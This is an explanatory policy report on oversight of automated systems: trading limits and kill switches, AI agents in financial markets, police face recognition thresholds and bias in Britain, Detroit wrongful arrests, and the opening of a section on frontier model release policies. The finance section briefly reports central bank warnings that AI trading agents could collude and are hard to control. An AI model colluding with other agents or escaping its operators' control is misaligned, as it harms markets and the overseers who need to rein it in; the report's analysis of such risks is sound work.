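But the limit will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. If bad news makes customers want to sell $250 million of shares, a firm with a $200 million limit will have to turn some of them away. This tempts firms to set high limits or let traders override them. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only if the risk department has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

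ESMA advises that traders should not be able to override these "hard blocks" themselves, or get round them by splitting an order into smaller ones. It also recommends "soft blocks", which trigger a warning at a lower level that a trader can dismiss. It expects firms to count how often each control is triggered. A limit is probably too tight if it triggers every day, and may be too loose if it never does.

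Stopping an algorithm also leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. A kill function could have cancelled Knight's outstanding orders, but it could not have reversed the completed trades that caused the loss. Stopping some algorithms can even increase the firm's risk. If an algorithm offsets the risk on options the firm has sold, switching it off leaves the firm exposed to later price movements. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage their open positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

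Automatic limits work only on things the firm can measure in time to cap them. In trading, these include the price and size of an order, the number of orders and the value of a position. Market manipulation is much harder to cap, because a trader can mislead others by placing orders and then cancelling them, even if each order is small and reasonably priced. For manipulation, RTS 6 relies on surveillance systems that produce alerts by the next trading day, and staff then investigate those alerts.

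### What supervisors say about AI in trading

RTS 6 does not mention AI, but its order limits apply to AI unchanged. A cap of $1 million per order blocks a $2 million order whether a fixed rule or a neural network produced it.

The testing requirements are harder to apply. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain or modify a machine-learning component. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, so most of the protection has to come from the trading rules.

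*AI in Trading* (2026), from the industry standards body FMSB, described the use of advanced AI in financial markets as still "relatively nascent" in February. A survey of British financial firms, published in October, found that 80% of those that answered in full used AI agents to support human decisions, while 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The groups overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent. The figures cover financial services in general, so they do not show how many firms let AI trade.

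Some customers can already use AI agents to trade. According to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*, at least ten brokers and software suppliers connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, although no regulator had written rules specifically for the practice. The FCA review did not recommend rushing to write any.

The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in financial markets over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank said in its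 *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, had already questioned whether existing rules were enough. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she argued that relying on a human to approve everything an agent does is probably unrealistic. Knight's staff watched the position grow and still could not stop it in time, which supports her argument.

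Breeden was also concerned about herding, in which many agents react to the same event in the same way. Limits on individual firms do not prevent this. If 50 firms each allow an agent to sell $100 million of shares, and all the agents react to the same news, they can sell $5 billion within minutes without any firm exceeding its limit. If the firms' limits all triggered at once, they could make matters worse, because buyers would leave the market along with sellers. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of agents cause herding.

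One remedy Breeden raised is a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI caused a collapse. Exchanges already have circuit breakers for falling prices. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes, as it did on four days in March 2020.

A halt gives people time to think, but it also stops trading by firms whose systems are working and by investors who urgently need cash. Investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which speeds up the fall. China dropped its market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days, partly for this reason. A circuit breaker based on prices halts trading whether faulty AI or bad news caused the collapse, so it would sometimes stop investors who have good reasons to sell.

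## Match thresholds in British police face recognition

Police face recognition systems report a possible match when the similarity score between two faces is above a preset match threshold. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. No British law sets the threshold. In 2024 police chiefs raised it for searches of the national police database because the software was biased, then reversed the change a month later.

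Those searches are retrospective, meaning police compare a still image, often from CCTV, with photographs of people they have arrested. All forces can run such searches. Live face recognition scans people as they walk past a camera. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

### How a live scan works

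Before a deployment, the police compile a watchlist of photographs of people they are looking for. They then point cameras at a busy street. The software finds each face in the video, compares it with every photograph on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score is above the match threshold, the software alerts officers. An officer compares the two images and decides whether to stop the person.

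The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested how the threshold affects the results of NEC's NeoFace software (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). The Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police were using NeoFace at the time. NPL recruited 405 people, mostly film extras and police cadets, who walked past police cameras about 4,000 times in total during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022.

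NPL later replayed the video with the participants' photographs on the watchlist to count how many of them the system missed. To count false alerts, it removed those photographs, leaving 178,000 police photographs of other people. NPL made this watchlist about 20 times larger than any the police had used so that the test would produce enough false alerts to study. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so NPL could scale the results down to a list of 10,000.

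On the busiest day, about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras on Oxford Street. The last column of the table applies NPL's rates to a crowd of that size and a watchlist of 10,000.

| Match threshold | Watchlisted people found | False alert rate, 178,000 photographs | Expected false alerts among 38,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | None |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 5 |
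| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 10 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 25 |

If 20 people on the watchlist were in that crowd, the police would find 17 of them at a threshold of 0.60 and get about five false alerts. At 0.56 they would find 19 and get 25 false alerts, or about ten more for each extra person found.

Face quality limits and watchlist size also affect the results. When NPL let the software process faces that were less clear or turned further from the camera, the share found at 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%, and the false alert rate rose from 0.25% to 0.30%. With a watchlist of 1,000 photographs instead of 10,000, the police could expect about one false alert at 0.60 every two days of that size.

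The share found may be lower in practice, because NPL told participants not to look down at their phones and photographed them within a day or two of filming them, while a police photograph may be years old.

The 4,000 trials produced no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64, but by the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.075%, or about 1.6 false alerts in the Oxford Street example. The true rate could be higher still, because the rule assumes independent trials, while each participant walked past about ten times and some people's faces are much more likely to produce false matches. Both false alerts at 0.62 came from the same person. If each participant counts as only one trial, the limit rises to about 16 false alerts.

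### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.60, with the looser face settings, the software found 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black participants on the watchlist. It found 90% of men and 87% of women. NPL judged that chance could explain these differences, though the result for Black women (83%, against 90% for everyone else) was very close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

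Age made a clearer difference. The software found 84% of participants aged 20 or under and 93% of those over 42. Part of the reason was height. Most of the young participants were cadets who came on the most crowded day, when taller people could block the camera's view of them. On that day the software found 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller people.

Most participants who had false alerts were Black or Asian. Mansfield found that at a threshold of 0.56, 33 people had at least one false alert, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White. White people made almost half of the walks. At 0.60, only seven people had a false alert, four of them Asian and three Black. NPL considered seven too few to show a significant imbalance.

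That conclusion deserves some caution. White people made up 42% of the participants, so if false alerts were equally likely for everyone, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 2%. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it isn't proof of bias, but the pattern is the same as at lower thresholds. NPL also treated a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but a small test may miss a real difference.

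NPL's estimates for a typical Met watchlist of 10,000 also show a racial gap at a threshold of 0.60. About one Black man in 4,300 and one Black woman in 4,700 would trigger a false alert, compared with fewer than one White person in 10,000. These rates are low, which is why NPL called the variation "quite limited". A force that scans millions of faces would still stop a disproportionate number of innocent Black people relative to their share of the crowd.

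### Who chooses the threshold

NPL recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above. The lowest setting that it tested with no false alerts was 0.64, but it did not single out that setting. A force that wants to avoid false alerts has a good reason to choose 0.64, but 0.60 is the software's default and finds more wanted people. Mansfield told MPs that the software was biased against Black people at low thresholds but that he believed the police did not use those settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

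Each police force sets its own match threshold and can lower it without permission from any outside body. The force has to comply with equality and data protection law, but a regulator or court will usually examine its choice only afterwards, if at all. By contrast, a US maker of an authorised eye test might need the FDA's permission before changing the test's sensitivity.

A single national match threshold would not work, because each company's software has its own scale. In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026) published a test of a second live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, to which a threshold of 0.64 on NEC's scale does not apply. A national rule would instead have to limit error rates and require each force to show that its settings keep within those limits.

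### The database threshold that police chiefs reversed

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken in custody, and police make around 25,000 face searches of it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A search returns a list of possible matches. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for other evidence.

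The database uses Cognitec software, which is different from the software the live cameras use. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test with 401 of the participants from 2022 and a database of about 180,000 photographs. The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Without a threshold, the correct person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

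A threshold matters when the person is not in the database, because without one the software always returns somebody. The table shows how often searches for people not in the database returned a wrong person.

| Threshold | Correct person found | Wrong match, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
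| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At 0.80 the rate was also high for Asian people (4.0%) and for people in their twenties (5.2%, against 0.1% for those aged 42 and over).

Press reports in December 2025 said that, at some settings, the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. That agrees with the 0.80 row, but the ratio is imprecise because the figure for White women comes from only about one false match in 800 searches. At 0.70 the ratio is about five, but the difference between the two rates is far larger. Ratios alone can therefore make a stricter threshold look less fair even when it reduces false matches for every group.

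A wrong match puts the person in the returned photograph at risk, and that person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person the police are looking for. NPL estimated who would be wrongly returned if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as people arrested nationally. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of those wrongly returned at the top of the list. White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those wrongly returned at the top. These estimates assume that the database has equal numbers from each group, which the real one does not.

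Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Liberty Investigates and the Guardian) that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

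At 25,000 searches a month, that drop would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The published figures do not include how many of those matches were correct, so the amount of useful information the police lost is unclear. When the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90 in NPL's test, the system still found the correct person 92% of the time, down from 99%. But the test used good photographs, and a blurred CCTV image may score poorly even against the right person, so the real loss was probably larger. The council could have estimated the loss by checking a sample of the lost leads.

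The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office said the software finds the correct person in over 99% of searches at that threshold. In NPL's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office's statement that bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances" is therefore not very reassuring.

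False matches are also likely to be more common in the real database because it is about 100 times larger than NPL's. Under the scaling rule NPL used for live recognition, a false match rate of 0.2% would rise to roughly 20%. This estimate is crude because the real database has a different mix of people.

### Do the human checks make up for the bias?

The Home Office's main defence is that officers must check every match and treat it as intelligence, not evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people the police had questioned because of a false match.

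A later inspection found that officers did not always make the required checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the findings, which the police inspectorate published in November. Some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and some acted on a match without enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the result, a mistake that has led to wrongful arrests in the United States. Inspectors also found that users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

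The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### The replacement has not arrived

An update might have reduced the bias sooner. The database was using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec says upgrades since 5.5 have made the software more accurate and much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

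The Home Office chose to replace the software with an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found the correct person in all 3,513 searches and returned no wrong matches, so there were no differences between groups. Differences appeared outside that range. At a much stricter threshold of 7727, for instance, it found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of White and 92.5% of Black people.

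This is much better than Cognitec's result, but NPL used the same good photographs and the same small database. By the rule of three, finding no false matches in about 3,900 searches is compatible with a false match rate of up to 0.08%. At that upper limit, searches of a database of 19 million photographs could produce a false match about 8% of the time. The real rate may be far lower, and the police could find out by testing the algorithm on the full database with typical CCTV images.

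In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, says forces will be able to adopt the new algorithm "from next year". Police therefore still appear to be using the old one, two years after their chiefs learned that it was biased.

### What the courts have required

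Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the first major British case over South Wales Police's live cameras in Cardiff. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached his right to privacy, because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate.

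The court also held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was, and it rejected Bridges's argument that using the cameras had been disproportionate, so the force could resume scanning once it had clearer rules and had checked for bias.

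The equality duty mainly governs how a public body makes decisions. A force that seriously considers evidence of bias can meet the duty and still use the system, though it may then face a separate discrimination claim. The reversal of the database threshold would be a good test of how much consideration is enough. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding people's rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

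The second major case concerned Shaun Thompson, a community worker. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the Met stopped him in central London in 2024 after its software mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Thompson says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. A stricter threshold may not prevent this kind of mistake. In NPL's test, photographs of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well above 0.64, although a pair of non-identical twins scored no higher than strangers.

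Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's September 2024 policy on live face recognition. In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, decided on 21 April 2026, the High Court held that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. The court rejected the argument that officers still had too much discretion over when, where and against whom they used the technology, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

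*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) points out that the challenge was narrow and left significant questions open. The court was deciding whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough, and a clear policy can still allow a high error rate. The judges also said that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of race discrimination (quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*), so the ruling does little to settle whether the system is fair. An appeal was planned, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026).

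### Arrests, false alerts and the critics

Police defend face recognition mainly by citing arrests. According to the Home Office, cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The cameras may have contributed, but nobody can tell how much without comparing the area with similar ones.

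The Met's reported error rate is also low. In the year to September 2025, it reported scanning about 3.1 million faces, making 962 arrests and recording ten false alerts, or about one per 310,000 faces. NPL's test was too small to prove a rate that low. Eight of the ten people falsely matched were Black. Ten cases are too few to estimate bias precisely, but the pattern is consistent with NPL's results at lower thresholds. The count also excludes any mistakes officers don't discover, which may happen if the person walks away before they can check.

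False alert rates don't measure the effect on people the software identifies correctly. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions. The police may have had good reasons to check the other 79, but those stops were still an intrusion. Scanning everyone else in the crowd was also an intrusion, which is why civil liberties groups call the technology "indiscriminate", as TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports.

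Critics also object that the police both choose the technology and judge whether it is good enough. No statute deals specifically with face recognition, and no independent body has to approve a system before a force uses it. In January 2026 the Home Office announced funding for 40 more face recognition vans, bringing the total to 50, according to Statewatch's *England*. Unlike the staged rollouts in Utah, this expansion did not depend on meeting a published error rate.

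### The law the government plans

The government opened a consultation on a new legal framework on 4 December 2025, the day it published NPL's database results, and closed it on 12 February 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises a law covering face recognition and similar technologies, with a single independent body to oversee them.

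Under the plans, the police will have to use face recognition proportionately and only where they believe wanted people could be present. Systems will need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A statutory code of practice will set more detailed rules. In extreme cases the new watchdog will be able to ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

Compulsory testing would bring policing closer to medicine, where outsiders examine the evidence before release. But testing protects people only if a bad result has consequences. NPL's database test was independent and found serious bias, but the police kept using the software. The law would therefore also need to set acceptable error rates, or specify who sets them, and require a new decision whenever a force lowers its threshold.

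The plans do not yet settle these points. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both technologies, supports the framework. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each technology works and is acceptable, how national standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He has seen forces run live deployments in different ways.

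On 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is due to contain the new rules. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that MPs would examine whether police technologies, including live face recognition, deliver the expected benefits. Until Parliament passes a law, forces can keep choosing their own thresholds.

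## Wrongful arrests in Detroit and the rules that followed

British police rely on officers to check each face recognition match before acting on it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 based on a match that came with a printed warning to check it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, helped represent Williams in the lawsuit that followed. Its *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false match.

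### How a blurred image led to an arrest

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills from the security video to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers, gives the fullest account of that search.

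The state police used two algorithms to search about 49 million photographs, including driving licence and arrest photographs. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams was ninth on one list, and the other list did not include him. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. A separate FBI system returned no candidates.

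A state police analyst chose Williams from the candidates, despite rating the still image "poor" and recording that the ears, eyebrows, hairline and jaw were not visible. A supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it.

The report sent to Detroit carried a notice in capitals that it was not probable cause to arrest anyone. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out Williams's side of the case, a detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six. The detective could not get the shop's staff to take part, so he showed the photographs to a security contractor who had only watched the video. Police had told her about the match, and she picked Williams while comparing the six photographs with a still from the video.

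The complaint alleges that the detective's warrant request omitted that she was not an eyewitness. A magistrate approved the request. Police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

### Which step failed

The software worked roughly as the state police had set it up to. It produced 486 candidates for one thief, so nearly all of them had to be wrong, or all of them if the database had no photograph of the thief.

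A better score on a standard test would not have changed this. King notes that the best algorithms reach 99.99% accuracy under ideal conditions on a database of 12 million police photographs. Those photographs average 113 pixels between the eyes, while the still image from Shinola had about 17 to 20. Software vendors told King they could reliably process faces with about 35 pixels between the eyes, if everything else about the image was nearly perfect. King argues that police should have been sceptical of any result from such a poor image.

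The line-up did the most damage because it looked like a second piece of evidence. The contractor, like the software, was looking for the face most like the one in the video. The software had already picked Williams out of millions of people for his resemblance to that image, so he was likely to stand out in a line-up of six.

Suppose there was a 5% chance that the match was correct. An eyewitness with a good memory might pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. If an eyewitness like that picked the suspect, the chance of guilt would rise from 5% to 24%. Someone comparing photographs with the video might pick a guilty suspect 90% of the time but an innocent lookalike 80% of the time, so the chance would rise only to 5.6%. (These figures are invented, but the difference between the two witnesses does not depend on the exact numbers.)

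Even a real eyewitness is less useful after a face recognition search, because an innocent person the software picks probably looks like the culprit. Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face, such as where the suspect was at the time, is much better. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft, and the detective never checked where he had been.

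### The 2024 settlement

Williams and the city settled on 28 June 2024. Detroit did not admit liability. It paid him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The full terms are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The table compares Detroit's rules under the settlement with what happened to Williams.

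| Step | Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Shoplifting | Only violent crimes and the most serious home invasions |
| Checking the image | Rated "poor" but used anyway | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and report any defects in those they use |
| Checking the match | Detroit police made no comparison of their own | A second examiner and a supervisor must agree |
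| Justifying a line-up | The match alone | A supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| Running the line-up | A non-eyewitness, with the detective in the room | A witness who saw the culprit in person, and an officer who does not know which person is the suspect |
| Making an arrest | The match and the line-up | Further independent evidence, and written approval from two commanding officers |

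The settlement bars arrests based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up. Detroit's first policy, from 2019, said that a match could never be the only basis for an arrest, but a detective could satisfy it by adding a line-up. In February 2023, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a false match and a line-up that used an outdated photograph.

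According to the ACLU (2024), officers who request searches must also complete training that covers the software's higher rate of misidentifying people of colour. The penalty for breaking the policy is dismissal. The court can enforce the settlement for four years, during which the police may not propose weaker rules.

The settlement sets no numerical standard for images. King recommended an automatic filter based on measures such as the number of pixels between the eyes. Detroit instead lets an examiner decide whether an image is suitable, and an examiner allowed the search that led to Williams.

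### An audit of past cases

The 2019 policy, which barred face recognition searches in shoplifting cases, took effect more than three months before police arrested Williams, but the department did not require detectives to apply it to matches they already had.

The settlement required Detroit's police to audit the arrests and warrants that had followed a face recognition match, much as a carmaker recalling a defective model has to trace the cars it has already sold. The audit had to use a log of searches that began in February 2017 and cover cases up to 10 August 2023. For each case, auditors had to record whether there was a line-up and what independent evidence supported the arrest. If there was no independent evidence, the police had to tell the prosecutor.

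The audit could have involved hundreds of matches. In 2020 alone, Detroit police requested 115 searches, and 60% of them produced a possible match, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site.

The police had 180 days to finish the audit. In 2026 a spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete, but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. The public therefore does not know how many arrests lacked independent evidence, or whether any convictions are in doubt.

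The settlement does not require Detroit police to publish the results of the audit or contact the people they arrested. This is a serious weakness compared with a vehicle recall, which is public and includes notifying owners. Prosecutors may pass the information to defence lawyers, as the ACLU points out, but someone who pleaded guilty years ago may no longer have a lawyer. The police department also audited itself, although its Civil Rights Division did the work rather than the detectives concerned.

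### Wrongful arrests elsewhere

The ACLU knows of at least 14 people in the US whom police have wrongfully arrested because of false face recognition matches, according to BridgeDetroit. The true number is probably higher, since many suspects never learn that police used the software. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches led to arrests. Police also arrested innocent people after mistaken identifications long before they had face recognition.

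One of the longest known detentions began in July 2025 and lasted six months. US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used facial recognition to link her to a crime there. Her lawsuit alleges that they treated the match as probable cause without any other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026). A Florida man sued several law enforcement agencies over a similar arrest in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026).

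Courts are starting to limit arrests based on face recognition. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a fraudulent cheque. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also held that the detective could not claim immunity at this stage, but did not decide what the detective did. The detective denies wrongdoing.

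Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that, in a case against police in Reno, Nevada, the department's liability depends on how it trained its officers. If many courts take this approach, departments will have a financial reason to train officers properly. But lawsuits come after the harm, and people can sue only if they find out why the police suspected them.

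### Who decides whether police can use AI

No US agency approves police software for accuracy as the FDA approves medical devices. The police department that wants a system usually chooses it, and it comes before local politicians only as a contract to approve. Detroit police bought their face recognition software for $1 million in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. The Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body that oversees the department, approved the first policy in 2019.

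Some cities have surveillance ordinances, which require elected officials to approve the technology itself. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance requires departments to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and get approval from the city's Board of Supervisors. Detroit passed a similar ordinance in 2021, four years after buying its facial recognition software. Councils can weigh whether residents want a technology, but they rarely have the expertise to test it.

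According to the ACLU's complaint, at least 20 other jurisdictions had banned police face recognition altogether by 2023, including Boston, Minneapolis and Vermont. BridgeDetroit reports that at least 15 states now restrict or regulate it.

A local rule may also not cover searches that another agency runs. Detroit has spent nothing on face recognition since 2022, because it can use the state police's system. Other Michigan departments can use that system too, and the Williams settlement does not bind them.

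### The rules for federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets common rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists many law enforcement uses, including face recognition, as presumed high-impact.

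Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions like those it will face in practice. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on people, and have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, keep humans responsible for decisions and give people a way to appeal.

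Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements for systems already in use. They must stop using any system that does not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after deciding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Small, temporary pilots are exempt.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, described the app as high-impact and already in use, but ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plans. The deadline was still about two months away, so the list does not show whether ICE met it. It is unclear how fully federal law enforcement met the deadline, because outsiders have to judge compliance largely from lists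 like this, which the agencies write themselves.

The memorandum amounts to self-certification, since each agency tests its own systems and grants its own waivers. The definition of high-impact AI is also open to dispute, because an agency could claim that a face recognition match is only a lead and therefore not a principal basis for an arrest. Police arrested Woodruff even though Detroit's policy treated matches in much the same way.

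### Do officers follow the rules?

Critics argue that rules like Detroit's achieve little because officers ignore them. Good evidence supports this where the rule is only a warning. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a warning that the match was not enough. According to Osorio's complaint, the Kentucky department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

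The problem is wider than a few well-known lawsuits. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on 23 police departments with detailed records of their facial recognition searches. It found that 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. An AI Incident Database entry from that month records at least eight people harmed by such practices.

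Ordinances can also fail to limit how police use face recognition. In 2022 the New Orleans city council restricted it to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the city's police had spent two years acting on live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras.

Detroit's record since the settlement looks better. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) reports 102 searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024. Police ran only nine in 2025, and the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that breached policy that year.

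Nine searches are too few to show that officers follow the rules. Even if the police count of violations is right, the true rate could be as high as 28% (at 95% confidence). Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, so officers had at most one chance to make an arrest on a match alone. The police also count their own violations, and people can disagree about whether a case involved face recognition. In another wrongful arrest lawsuit, Detroit police deny having used face recognition, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*.

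The drop in searches is probably the settlement's clearest benefit, although the number had started falling before the stricter policy took effect in August 2024. Fewer searches mean fewer false matches, whether or not officers handle each one correctly. They also mean fewer leads in murders and robberies. Nobody can say how much this has hurt investigations, because the department has no figures on how often face recognition led to an arrest or conviction.

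Detroit's rules are also harder for a detective to ignore than a warning in capitals. An arrest now needs two commanding officers' signatures, and the face recognition report must accompany any warrant request that names the suspect, so prosecutors can see how weak a match is. The court's power to enforce these rules ends in June 2028, and after that the Board of Police Commissioners could relax them.

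## Claude Fable 5 and how frontier models are released and withdrawn

Detroit police used face recognition for nearly two years before anyone approved a policy for it. Developers of frontier models usually have a policy before they release a model, but they write it themselves and judge whether they have followed it. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale on 9 June 2026, after the model passed the company's own checks. Three days later Anthropic switched it off for every customer because of a US government directive, and it was available again on 1 July.

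### How developers decide

Developers' release policies depend heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The maker of an eye test has to show that the test does one job well enough. The developer of a frontier model also has to find out whether the model is too good at other things, such as hacking or helping to design a biological weapon.

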